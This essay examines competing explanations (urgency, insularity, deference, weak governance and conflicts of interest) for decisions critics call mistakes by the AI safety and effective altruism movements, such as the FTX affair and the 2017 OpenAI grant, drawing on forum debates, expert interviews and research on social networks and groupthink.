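# Insularity, deference, weak governance and conflicts of interest as explanations for the AI safety movement's mistakes

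## The disputed mistakes and the five explanations

The AI safety movement is the network of researchers, funders, charities and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Many fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control such systems. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, wiping out the fortune of one of the movement's largest donors. Since then, members and critics have argued about a series of decisions that look bad in hindsight and what caused them. One explanation is that people in the movement believed time was short and so skipped ordinary precautions. Four rival explanations are a closed social network, deference to admired leaders, inexperience at running organisations, and conflicts of interest.

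### The movement and its overlap with effective altruism

The movement began with a few small institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research charity in California, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. From 2009, their ideas found readers on the web forum LessWrong. Large-scale funding came later, mostly from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Many safety researchers now work inside the companies that build the most advanced systems: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Others in the movement want those companies to stop, including the campaign group PauseAI, which protests and lobbies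 for a halt to the development of frontier models.

Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its early members gave to global health charities. By the late 2010s a good number had concluded that work on AI risk did more good than anything else they could fund, and EA became the source of much of AI safety's money and staff. The two movements still only partly overlap, since an effective altruist may care only about malaria, and many AI safety researchers entered the field through computer science departments and never joined EA.

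It is hard to say who belongs to the AI safety movement because its members cannot agree on a name. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical essay, says members gave up "AI safety" for "AI alignment" after outsiders took over the first label, then lost the second in the same way. Yudkowsky's "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which he meant to be impossible to co-opt, never caught on. Without an agreed name, the movement has no membership list either, so when critics cite an embarrassing person as a member, defenders can always deny that the person belongs.

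### Which decisions, and who calls them mistakes

A misstep here means a decision or omission that informed critics inside or near the movement call a mistake by the movement's own aims. This excludes complaints from people who think the whole project is misguided, but the remaining critics still disagree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 whether their community had made any big mistakes, and found no consensus. The most common themes included insularity, too little independent thought, too much theory, support for the leading AI companies, and a long neglect of policy. Some respondents complained about advocacy for an unhelpful pause in AI development, which is nearly the opposite of complaining that the movement neglected policy.

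Belief that time was short is missing from that list of common themes. This is weak evidence against the urgency explanation, because respondents were asked what the mistakes were and only incidentally what caused them, and because nobody from MIRI, which many respondents criticised, took part. But respondents did mention insularity and the lack of independent thought in answer to the same question.

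A few people doubt that there is much to explain. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a retrospective by former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, one reader argued that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that any effort to draw attention to powerful AI would lead some people to race to build it. If so, the movement may never have had a clearly better option. Another reader blamed a more general cause, "humans being really bad at strategy and philosophy".

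Five cases carry most of the argument:

1. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had pledged much of his fortune to EA causes, AI safety among them, before the exchange failed; a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Prominent effective altruists had vouched for him, and charities close to the movement had taken his money.
2. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and gained a seat on its board. Critics say the grant lent respectability to an organisation that went on to lead the race for advanced AI.
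3. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to AI safety, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.
4. For most of its history the movement put its effort into technical research and private persuasion. It turned to legislation and public campaigning in strength only around 2023.
5. Safety researchers have joined, advised, helped to found and publicly vouched for AI companies. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a commentary on Ngo's retrospective, reports that he counts too much trust in Anthropic among the movement's errors, as a repeat of its earlier trust in OpenAI.

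FTX is the least typical case, and people dispute whether it counts as an AI safety failure at all. Nobody at the exchange was making a decision about AI. Bankman-Fried committed an old kind of fraud, misusing customers' deposits, and he fooled professional investors who had no connection with EA. Researchers who study neural networks can reasonably ask what this has to do with them. The argument for counting it is that people from EA organisations ran FTX's philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, which made AI safety one of its main causes, and that safety groups had made plans around its grants.

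Separating Bankman-Fried's fraud from the movement's trust in him resolves much of this dispute. Critics can fault the movement because its leading figures endorsed him and relied on him without enough checking, which is an error in judging a person and overseeing institutions. That error still might not share a cause with the decisions about AI. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective blamed utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, for FTX "but not for OpenAI". An explanation that fits only FTX is little help in understanding AI safety, so much of the evidence has to come from the other four cases.

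### The urgency explanation

According to the urgency explanation, people in the movement made mistakes because they believed that dangerous AI was near and that there was no time for ordinary care. Ordinary care includes checking references, conducting audits, getting second opinions, and spending years building an institution before anyone needs it.

Anna Salamon gives the most careful account of the underlying reasoning. She co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity in Berkeley that taught reasoning skills to many people in the movement. Various people had told her that they had put parts of normal life on hold because AI was an emergency. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, asked when this makes sense. A person can always get more done on a narrow task by borrowing from the future, for example by skipping sleep, running up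 credit card debt or calling in favours. Whether this is wise depends first on the time-scale. Someone with five hours to fix a problem may be right to stay up all night, while someone with a year should go to bed.

Whether overwork is worthwhile also depends on how well the person knows the remedy. A homeowner who will lose the house unless the mortgage is paid knows exactly what is needed, so a period of mind-numbing overtime may be worth it. Salamon argued that when people don't accurately understand the solution, their general abilities are more likely to help than whatever they gain by wearing those abilities down, even when the deadline is close.

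She said she didn't know when the period of highest risk would come. It would not surprise her much if it came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty. She concluded that the community should mostly build long-term capacities, more because it understood its situation poorly than because of any forecast. This makes the urgency explanation harder to refute than it first appears, because its defender doesn't have to show that the movement's forecasts were too early. People could be right about the date and still go wrong by using up their resources on plans they had little reason to believe in.

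Salamon wrote about burnout, though, and her examples are of individuals who lose their hobbies or exhaust themselves in marginal internships, so applying her argument to boards and grants is an extrapolation. It has some basis, because her list of resources worth protecting includes accurate trust in one another's words, practice at accomplishing things in groups, and an understanding of the wider culture. A movement short of these might well misjudge a donor, mishandle a boardroom fight and come late to politics. On this reading, urgency harms the movement years before the bad decision, and some of the rival explanations refer to the deficits it causes.

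Her evidence is what she had seen and heard among people she knew. She had no comparison group of similar people who expected AI to come late. She also noticed the same habit of treating everything as an emergency on Twitter and among her Lyft drivers, which suggests that beliefs about AI may not cause it. She described an opposite effect too, in which a brush with danger can lead people to drop stale obligations, face small conflicts and attempt more original research. So the belief that danger is near does not by itself produce carelessness. By the time of *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025), her argument had moved to method. She argued that trying to do good on a large scale by calculating consequences directly tends to fail, and that ethical rules of thumb make the task more manageable.

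Another CFAR co-founder, who writes as Valentine, mainly blamed fear. He left the organisation in 2018 and later concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". Soon after FTX fell, he argued that fight-or-flight is a mistaken response to a threat that no action in the next few minutes can affect, that people in this state make things worse when they try to help, and that FTX was an example. He stressed that none of this showed AI risk to be unreal. Several readers replied that they felt no such terror and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One gave the counterexample of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days and must work through a hundred thousand combinations on the lock. The prisoner should hurry even though no particular minute is decisive.

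People were still raising versions of this worry in 2026. Willison (2026) shared "The contagion of fear", an essay by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill responding to a former Anthropic employee's statement that many researchers there believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Cantrill recalled once causing unjustified panic among less technical peers when he was young. In his story, alarm spreads from people with technical authority to people without it, which is close to the deference explanation.

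In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus repeated his charge that a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, published in 2025, was "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, since investors pay more for a technology they think is imminent. That incentive would exist even if the forecast of early arrival were correct. The charge also doesn't show that anyone in the movement made a worse decision as a result. It concerns why a belief in urgency might spread, and it is as much about conflict of interest as about urgency.

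Acting on early dates can be a deliberate choice. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should plan for AI to arrive early even though the date is uncertain. The commenter reasoned that less will have changed by then, so plans are easier to target, and that effort counts for more in the worlds where AI arrives early because they are more dangerous. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of PauseAI US, argues instead that most revisions to forecasts change nothing for someone with a strong plan, though it accepts that some policies are more sensitive to dates than a pause is. If the essay is broadly right, forecasts have influenced fewer decisions than the urgency explanation requires.

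### Urgency, haste and inevitability

Urgency is the belief that dangerous AI will arrive soon, and haste is making a particular decision quickly, whatever the reason. Either can occur without the other. A funder who expects dangerous AI within five years may still spend nine months checking a grantee's accounts, and a charity director who thinks it is fifty years away may sign a donor's contract unread because the tax year ends on Friday.

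Critics easily confuse a rushed decision with the belief behind it, because the decision is visible and the belief usually isn't. Evidence that a board or a grantmaker moved fast supports the urgency explanation only slightly, since people also hurry because they fear a leak or a rival, or because nobody told them that such decisions normally take longer. Messages or minutes from the time that tie the rush to an expected date for AI would be much stronger evidence.

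A third idea, inevitability, often accompanies these two. Ngo uses the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" for a pattern in which a person is so certain of an outcome that he thinks his own contribution hardly matters, and so ends up pushing the world towards it. Someone can reason this way whether he expects advanced AI next year or in 2070. Helping to start an AI company because somebody will supposedly build advanced AI anyway is therefore not, on its own, an example of urgency.

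### Four rival explanations

Insularity is reliance on a small group whose members share friends, employers, funders and sources of information. Whether a group is insular depends on whether people who don't need its approval can get bad news to it. Twenty specialists in a rare disease may not be insular, because they may work for twenty different hospitals, publish for readers they don't know and accept corrections from statisticians who have never met them. Even several thousand people can be insular if they read the same forum and hope for grants from the same foundation.

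Deference means adopting a judgment because a respected person holds it, without checking the reasons. Nobody can check everything, and a patient who trusts a surgeon is usually being sensible, because an outside body licensed the surgeon, the hospital records how the operations turn out, and the surgeon is skilled in what the patient needs. Critics use the word for trust that lacks these supports, as when people accept an admired philosopher's opinion of a businessman's honesty. If many people defer in turn, the result is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and add no information of their own. Ten endorsements may then be no stronger evidence than the first alone. An insular group need not be deferential, since its members can argue fiercely with one another while all relying on the same bad information.

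The third rival explanation is governance inexperience. In AI safety, "governance" usually refers to public policy (laws, treaties and standards for AI). For a charity or a company, it refers to the work of boards, audits and due diligence, meaning the checks one makes before trusting a partner with money or power. These take different skills, and a person who can draft an excellent bill may never have read a balance sheet. Here, governance inexperience means a lack of skill in overseeing organisations, unless it is marked as the policy sense, which covers inexperience with legislatures, officials and public opinion.

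Inexperience can look exactly like bad intent from outside. A trustee might not ask who controls the bank account because she is new and the question doesn't occur to her, or because she is dishonest and already knows the answer. Telling which is true requires finding out what she knew at the time. The remedies also differ, because an experienced colleague on the board would probably have corrected a new trustee, but a dishonest one would have worked around the colleague.

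A conflict of interest is a personal, romantic, financial or career stake that could bias a person's judgment in a role of trust. When a grant officer's partner applies for a grant, the officer has a conflict before deciding anything, even if the decision turns out to be fair. It becomes corruption if the officer knowingly trades the decision for personal gain. Sensible institutions therefore routinely ask people to disclose their stakes and stand aside, without implying that they have done anything wrong.

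A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* thought that the conflicts of interest in and around EA "literally could not run deeper". The commenter wrote that one Meta co-founder largely funds that community and that many influential effective altruists have a financial stake in existing AI companies. Separately, the commenter complained that others were too confident that advanced AI was close. The comment gives no figures for the holdings, and figures would show only that the stakes existed. A critic would still have to show that they changed a particular decision.

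## What critics wrote after FTX, and the replies

Much of the case for the rival explanations comes from effective altruists writing in the three months after FTX failed. They were criticising effective altruism as a whole, and some of their examples have nothing to do with AI. But most of the people who wrote the longest critique worked on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers), and the funders they complained about also paid for much of AI safety.

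### Governance failures before FTX

Some users of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, called the collapse of FTX a one-off. In November 2022 James Fodor replied that it fitted a pattern going back to the movement's beginnings. He wrote as a long-standing member with no inside knowledge of FTX.

His argument starts from how EA organisations begin, as small groups of like-minded people with very large ambitions and little career experience. In his experience such people enjoy talking about philosophy, outreach and career choice, and see little prestige in audits or record keeping. They also copy the start-up habit of finding talented, committed people, giving them money and leaving them alone. So nobody builds the checks that would catch a careless or dishonest colleague, and personal trust has to do the work instead. He gave six examples:

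- At the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, weak financial oversight led to the theft of more than $100,000 in 2009.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's events, had poor records, a rapid turnover of executives and too little board oversight between 2016 and 2019.
- 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, kept inadequate financial records in 2018.
- People reported poor oversight, unhealthy power dynamics and other harmful practices at MIRI and CFAR in 2015–2017.
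- People reported similar problems at Leverage Research, an organisation on the edge of EA, in 2017–2019.
- FTX and its Future Fund had loose norms about boards, and about conflicts of interest between funders and grantees, in 2021–2022.

Fodor admitted that he had no data on whether comparable movements do better, and that governance at the older organisations had improved. The first admission weakens his case considerably, because six failures in thirteen years, across a movement with many organisations, might be ordinary for young charities. The failures also differ in kind, and a missing ledger needs a different remedy from an abusive workplace. But the urgency explanation fits the list poorly. It is hard to see how a belief that advanced AI was near would lead a careers charity to keep poor accounts, and the 2009 theft came long before the events that most critics attribute to short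 deadlines.

Fodor's post also doesn't distinguish lack of skill from lack of interest. People who have never sat on a board improve when an accountant joins them, but people who find accountancy dull may never recruit one, or may ignore her. He also mentioned that colleagues in EA often share a background, socialise together and date one another, which are matters of insularity and conflict of interest. His post is the best early statement of the governance explanation, but it doesn't separate it from those other two.

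The replies were mostly friendly. A newcomer thought EA still had the mentality of a small movement, in which everyone assumes that anyone who claims to be an effective altruist means well. Word of bad behaviour reaches everybody in a small group, but in a large one the offender can move to a different crowd. The newcomer disagreed that members idolise their leaders, and expected to be thanked for a well-argued objection to one of them. Other readers discussed whether EA attracts psychopaths. One objected that most people who abuse or defraud others are psychologically ordinary, so an organisation's processes should work whoever the offender is.

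### How the community reasons and whom it trusts

In January 2023 about ten anonymous effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, which is more than 20,000 words long. They had started discussing it the previous summer and written most of it before FTX failed. This makes it harder to accuse them of hindsight, though they kept revising it until January.

Their main argument about epistemics, meaning how a community forms its beliefs, has two premises. The first is that a group's ability to get things right depends less on how clever and unbiased its members are than on who they are and how they treat one another. They base this on research on collective intelligence, which they read as favouring groups that are diverse, egalitarian and open to many sources of information. The second is that EA tries to improve its thinking almost entirely by training individuals to notice their own biases,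 while its members come from similar backgrounds, trust powerful leaders too much and read a narrow range of material. If both premises are right, EA should have blind spots that its members can't fix by becoming more rational as individuals.

A former researcher at a prominent EA organisation answered the authors at length, and they replied point by point. The researcher objected to the first premise on the grounds that the literature on diversity is mixed. The authors agreed and withdrew their statement that diversity helps along "essentially all dimensions". Their argument still holds in a weaker form. If only some kinds of diversity help, a critic has to say which kind EA was missing and which error it would have prevented.

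One commenter argued that left-wing effective altruists were more suspicious of cryptocurrency than others, and that some had warned about Bankman-Fried, but that they were few and the community overlooked them. A reader who otherwise disliked the authors' politics accepted the general point that people with different outlooks notice different problems. The former researcher suspected that the authors wanted diversity only to the extent that it would make EA more left-wing.

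The critics cited FTX itself as evidence of the blind spots. They quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who observed that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund's own existence, and therefore doubted that such people could foresee threats to humanity. The researcher replied that this played on two meanings of "existential risk". Everyone already agreed, the researcher said, that EA had managed the risks of working with Bankman-Fried badly, but this had no bearing on whether it assessed the risk of extinction correctly. The critics answered that the two are connected, because the loss of FTX's money reduced the amount of research on existential risk. They added that a simple mapping of what the field depended on would have exposed the danger.

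The researcher has the stronger argument on forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), an editorial from *The Economist*, credits effective altruists with repeated success in predicting AI's rapid progress, which would be odd if they were poor forecasters in general. But the authors' answer is stronger on missteps, because people can be right about a technology and still fail to consider what happens if their largest new donor goes bankrupt.

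The authors traced deference to EA's emphasis on numbers, which they said leads members to treat intellectual ability as a single quantity. On that view, it makes sense to trust whoever has the most of it, and there is little reason to want people who think differently. Members would then accept decisions from admired people without seeing the reasons, and discount outsiders, whom they assume to be less rational. The researcher defended treating ability as a single quantity, pointing out that a general factor of intelligence explains about 40–50% of the variation in how people perform on any given cognitive task. Even on that figure, half or more of the variation has other sources, and a test score doesn't measure a person's honesty or knowledge of the subject. The authors made a similar point, that being clever doesn't make someone worth deferring to on every topic.

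Critics had a good example in Bankman-Fried, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed for three and a half hours. People in EA asked for his views on matters from AI safety to theories of history, although his only distinction was making a lot of money. Both sides agreed that EA had been careless about whom it gave a platform.

The critics complained that effective altruists mistake seniority and "value-alignment" for expertise. They wrote that members seldom use "value-alignment" to mean just a wish to do good, and usually mean accepting a set of views that includes utilitarianism, a particular method of choosing causes and a particular approach to existential risk. They said funders and employers prefer an inexperienced person who shares these views to an expert who doesn't. They also complained that reading lists treat blog posts by prominent members with little relevant training as settled knowledge,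 sometimes against the writers' wishes, while members leave whole disciplines, such as disaster risk reduction, unread.

The researcher replied that the complaint was really about which views EA holds, and that if the orthodox approach to existential risk is correct, hiring people who accept it is a good idea. This is a fair reply to the general objection, since most organisations prefer staff who believe in the mission. But it doesn't work for a role such as finance director, which requires accounting skills that agreement about the far future can't replace.

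Each side also accused the other of choosing experts to suit its conclusions. The authors said effective altruists cite the credentials of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, when he warns that AI could threaten humanity, but ignore climate scientists of similar standing who give comparable warnings about climate change. The researcher said the authors dismissed climate economics, whose models project higher incomes in 2100 despite warming. The authors thought those models were unsuited to extreme cases. Neither side proposed a rule for deciding whose expertise counts that would bind it even when it disliked the result.

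### Pseudonyms and the demand for an example

The most contested part of the critique concerns criticism itself. The authors published it separately, with their proposed reforms, as *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*. They distinguished shallow critiques from deep ones. A shallow critique suggests an adjustment, such as rating some charitable programme 12% higher, and uses the community's own vocabulary. A deep critique suggests that something fundamental is wrong, or criticises prominent people, or sounds as if an outsider wrote it. EA welcomes the first and resists the second, they argued, and the reason is largely money:

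1. Most people who do EA work live on money from EA funders, because few others will pay for it.
2. The funders are few, and their staff know one another well. Someone who offends one of them may expect the others to hear of it.
3. Funders say they welcome disagreement, but an applicant can't check this in advance, and the applicant sees few grants going to people with unorthodox views.
4. A sensible applicant therefore keeps deep criticism private, or publishes it under a false name.

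If this is right, EA is insular in a way that can lead to mistakes, because the people best placed to report bad news need the approval of those who would have to hear it.

The authors offered two cases. One was an entry in EA's 2022 contest for criticism of itself. The entrant, who used a pseudonym for fear of career damage, warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried and won nothing. Readers heavily downvoted a related comment that gave reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, and its author eventually deleted it. The other case was *Democratising Risk*, a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised some EA approaches to existential risk. Cremer and Kemp reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors over it. The anonymous authors said several senior figures tried to stop its publication, mostly for fear that it would offend funders. The former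 researcher reported seeing no evidence that the paper was received as Cremer and Kemp claimed.

Critics also objected to the forum's voting system, a complaint that is easier to check. Established users' votes count for more, in some cases ten or sixteen times as much as a new user's, and comments with low enough scores are hidden. A comment with a score of minus five after fifteen votes may have been upvoted by thirteen users and downvoted by two whose votes carry more weight. The system does favour established opinion, but the scores don't show whether the hidden comments were any good.

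One reader asked the authors for at least one concrete example of a high-quality deep critique that EA had failed to consider properly. Another reader suggested the contest entry on conflicts of interest. Someone replied that the entry was relevant, but thought it would have had more effect with fewer words on conflicts of interest in the abstract and more on saying that crypto was bad. The reader who had suggested the entry answered that it did say crypto was bad.

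The contest entry is probably the best example available. It appeared before the collapse, named the right person and won no prize. But it is only one example, and everyone discussing it already knew that FTX had collapsed. To show that the judges were closed to unwelcome criticism, rather than that they misjudged one entry among many, a critic would need to check how the other deep critiques in the contest did.

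When the former researcher pressed the same point, the authors replied that a chilling effect stops people from publishing, "so of course there are few examples to point to". They added *Democratising Risk* and their own post as examples. The researcher found this circular, since anyone can publish under a pseudonym and then cite the pseudonym as proof of danger. As a counterexample, the researcher said that Leopold Aschenbrenner had been very young when he criticised EA views on economic growth, and that the community rewarded him richly. The researcher also said that a recent post using interest rates to question EA's forecasts for AI had won wide support, although the researcher had never heard of its writers.

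The authors' answer may leave their claim open to other tests, but published critiques can't settle it, because good ones would be rare whether fear kept them off the forum or nobody had any to offer. The definition of a deep critique adds to the problem, because it says that readers tend to respond to one with hostility. Anyone who points to a critique that readers liked, as the researcher did, may be told that it must have been shallow.

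The claim can be tested in other ways. If funders frighten people into silence, people who leave EA-funded jobs should start publishing criticism they had held back, and some should have dated drafts of it. An anonymous survey should find members more reluctant to criticise funders than to criticise people with no power over their income. A funder could compare how its critics' later applications fared with those of similar applicants who had kept quiet. Several commenters on the authors' post provided a little evidence for the claim by describing how they had stayed silent for fear of losing money or access. But people who reply to a post about fear are a selected group, so their comments show that the fear exists, not how common it is or whether it is justified.

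Pseudonyms are ambiguous evidence too. A person who had recently criticised EA's culture under a pseudonym wrote that the authors' account didn't describe his or her reasons for using one, and that spreading power more widely would not have changed the decision. This person suggested that critics may fear retaliation, rightly or wrongly, or may use pseudonyms because this community, unlike most, takes anonymous criticism seriously. In that last case, frequent pseudonyms would be a sign of openness.

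Another reply was that EA had considered many deep critiques and found them bad. The authors had recommended anti-capitalist and postcolonial writers in particular, and one reader accused them of assuming these writers were right without arguing for it. Another pointed out that no movement would give "enthusiastic funding" to people who call it morally corrupt. These replies are a good answer to the demand that EA adopt a particular politics, but they don't answer the warning about Bankman-Fried, which was a claim about one donor's trustworthiness that a person of any politics could have investigated.

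### Power and due diligence

Cremer made her own case to general readers in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), published by the news site Vox. In May 2022, six months before the collapse, she had said on a podcast that EA had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". In her view, members acquired and used influence but rarely examined it. She also argued that effective altruists studied rare disasters and urged others to prepare for them, yet tied their reputation to a man about whom allegations of shady conduct were apparently easy to find. She concluded that they had "chosen ignorance over due diligence", and that the movement needed to become humbler and less centralised.

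Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first long reply there, by a user called JWS, found some of her concerns very legitimate despite "a few potshots". JWS also noted that she did not treat utilitarianism or longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly in deciding what to do now) as the main cause of the affair. Her explanation is institutional, so on her account a different philosophy would not have prevented the affair if the same few people had still been in charge of money and reputation.

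A less sympathetic reader compared advising people to avoid such risks by knowing more to telling an investor to avoid losses by learning tomorrow's share prices. The comparison is fair for the fraud if outsiders had no way to detect it, but not for allegations that were already circulating, because looking into those took only time and a willingness to hear the answer. How much information was available has to be established separately for each person who vouched for Bankman-Fried.

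Cremer's two premises also support different remedies. If the problem was a lack of checking, a centralised movement with a good investigator would have done better. Decentralisation is the remedy only if concentrated power prevented the checking, for example because nobody wanted to question a donor on whom everyone relied. Another forum writer, who thought EA could not go back to trusting people by default, accepted that members might either build institutions that vouch for people, perhaps under democratic control, or give still more authority to whoever ended up in charge, though both would be expensive.

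The anonymous authors had made the most democratic proposals. They wanted EA's funders to make grants collectively within five years, using methods such as rotating panels or randomly chosen members, with advice from subject experts. They also asked for outside evaluations of grantmakers within six months and detailed reporting of conflicts of interest. The former researcher objected that most charities aren't democracies, that voters would often lack the time or ability to judge grants, and that an electorate of effective altruists would still be a narrow slice of humanity. The researcher suggested running one fund democratically to see whether anyone gave to it, but doubted that Moskovitz would. Both sides wanted EA organisations to move closer to ordinary standards of governance, a position much closer to Fodor's complaint than to Cremer's.

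The anonymous authors also raised a broader conflict of interest, suggesting that EA's beliefs matched the interests of its technology donors suspiciously well. The researcher replied that most technology philanthropists have nothing to do with EA, and that many effective altruists would like AI progress to slow down or stop, which would hurt anyone who had invested in AI companies. The authors then retreated to a softer claim about insularity, that EA had absorbed the culture of the San Francisco Bay Area and with it some of the assumptions of technology companies. Nobody in the exchange identified a grant or a decision that a donor's financial stake had changed.

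A second essay in Vox, by the journalist Dylan Matthews, also blamed culture. *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* quotes his verdict that the problem was a "deeply immature and myopic" movement that needed to grow up, rather than billionaire money or longtermism in itself. The respondent thought this was partly right, but that the direction Matthews then took was mistaken in an important way. Immaturity is too vague an explanation, because it could mean that people lacked experience, admired their leaders too much, or hadn't learned to keep their friendships out of their work.

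### Interviews with 17 AI safety experts

Almost all of this concerns EA in general. Euan McLean's interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* deal more directly with the AI safety movement. *Big picture AI safety introduction* explains that he asked all 17 experts a standard list of questions but kept the conversations open-ended, because he wanted ideas too vague for a conventional survey. He then grouped the answers himself. When he reports that eight people held a view, the other nine may have agreed, disagreed or never discussed it, so each number is a minimum.

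| Mistake named | Respondents (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract theoretical argument | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Neglect of public outreach and policy | 3 |
| Advocating a pause in AI development | 3 |

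Haste is as absent from the main themes as urgency, although McLean left some less popular themes out of his figures.

The eight respondents mostly used "insular" to mean intellectually isolated. Two criticised the movement for dismissing researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination. Two wanted more contact with universities, because work that appears only on forums gets less peer review. Two thought that people trained in mathematics and computing undervalue other disciplines, and two complained about jargon. But researchers who are isolated in these ways might still hear bad news about a donor as early as anyone else.

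Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought that groups such as MIRI had kept too much of their research secret, which kept it from people who could have found the mistakes. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US suspected that the movement's isolation was deliberate, because its members preferred to work with people who shared their views.

Respondents said many people adopt the opinions of a few leaders, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, called it "hero worship". Ole Jorgensen thought there were probably "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If he is right, asking people whether they defer will produce an underestimate. But the interviews also revealed more opposition to the field's standard views than McLean's team had expected, which is evidence that people were not merely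 copying their leaders.

The three who thought the movement was too close to the companies worried about conflicts of interest in the strict sense. Safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind may have reasons to want their employer to build advanced AI first, and some have contracts that limit what they can say, in certain cases for life. Daniel Filan compared the situation to climate campaigners founding the three biggest oil companies. But he also thought a movement needs some people working inside companies and others applying pressure from outside, and he found it hard to tell which works better.

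A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* warned against treating the 17 respondents as representative, since most of them seemed to work for AI companies, for Open Philanthropy or for its allies and grantees. One respondent, Adam Gleave, runs FAR AI, the research organisation that published the interviews. This mix of respondents probably makes the count for conflicts of interest too low, because people seldom volunteer that their own salary distorts their judgment. The count for insularity may be too high or too low, because insiders know the network best but also benefit from its being closed.

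Even a perfect sample would not show what caused the mistakes. The eight experts who called the movement insular and the four who said it defers too much could all be right, even if neither insularity nor deference caused the 2017 grant or Altman's dismissal. To show that either did, someone would have to find a warning that did not reach the people deciding, or a judgment they accepted from others without checking.

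## How each explanation would produce mistakes, and how to tell them apart

Such evidence is easier to recognise if we know how each explanation would lead to a mistake. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have studied most of the mechanisms outside AI, in settings such as diamond markets, juries and queues for kidneys. Their work supports some of the critics' claims and undermines others, including a few that critics tend to treat as obvious.

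### Closed networks, and trust in place of checks

Sociologists call a network closed when its members are so densely connected that no one escapes the others' notice. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, Burt (2000) compared two imaginary people, James and Robert, with the same number of contacts. James's contacts all belong to his own group, while Robert's include people from two others. News spreads within a group before it reaches other groups, so Robert hears more of it sooner, while James hears the same things several times. Burt's index of how much a person's contacts overlap is about twice as high for James (30.9 against 14.8). If James were a grant officer and asked five friends about a donor, all five might repeat the same person's opinion.

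Closure also has a benefit. Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, argued that members of a closed network can punish a cheat together, which makes trusting one another less risky. One of his examples was the rotating-credit association, whose members pay into a pot at each meeting and take turns receiving it. Anyone whose turn comes early could disappear with the money, so the arrangement works only among people who can hold one another to account. A small movement that relies on personal trust instead of auditors is doing something similar, and it may be saving a lot of money.

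But the threat of punishment only works if members can see the cheating and are able to act on it. Friends notice an unpaid debt, but they can't see a company's ledgers, and they will find it hard to shun a man who pays their salaries. In affinity fraud, a swindler exploits this weakness in a church, ethnic community or club he belongs to. Members take his membership as evidence of honesty, and early investors recruit their friends. Bernard Madoff, whose investment scheme collapsed in 2008, found many of his clients through Jewish charities and country clubs. This kind of trust can also weaken without a swindler. Coleman cited the wholesale diamond market as a success, but Richman, in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that trust among diamond merchants has since eroded, along with their confidence in the trade's private arbitration.

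It is also unclear whether a closed network carries information well. *Bandwidth and Echo*, a blog post about Burt's work, contrasts two hypotheses. The bandwidth hypothesis is that extra connections give bad news more routes to the people who need it. The echo hypothesis is that a closed network mostly reinforces what its members were already inclined to believe, because people are selective about what they disclose in casual conversation. Burt found that closure is associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust. If the echo hypothesis is right, an insular movement should be too suspicious of its critics as well as too trusting of its friends, and researchers doing a case study should look for both.

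### What the research on groupthink supports

Critics often describe insularity and deference together as groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1971 to explain disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) summarises the theory and then criticises it. Janis thought that a close-knit group was at risk if it was also cut off from outsiders, had a leader who pushed a favourite option, lacked methodical procedures, or was under stress. Its members would then seek agreement at the expense of criticism. They would censor themselves and mistake silence for consent, and some would act as "mindguards" who kept unwelcome facts from the rest. As a result, the group would consider few options and make no plans for failure.

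Much of Janis's theory of groupthink has done badly in tests. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the case studies and eleven laboratory experiments. Janis considered cohesion the most important cause, but the experiments gave it little or no support. In several of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, perhaps because it is easier to contradict a friend than a stranger. Aldag describes a later experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held, and seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

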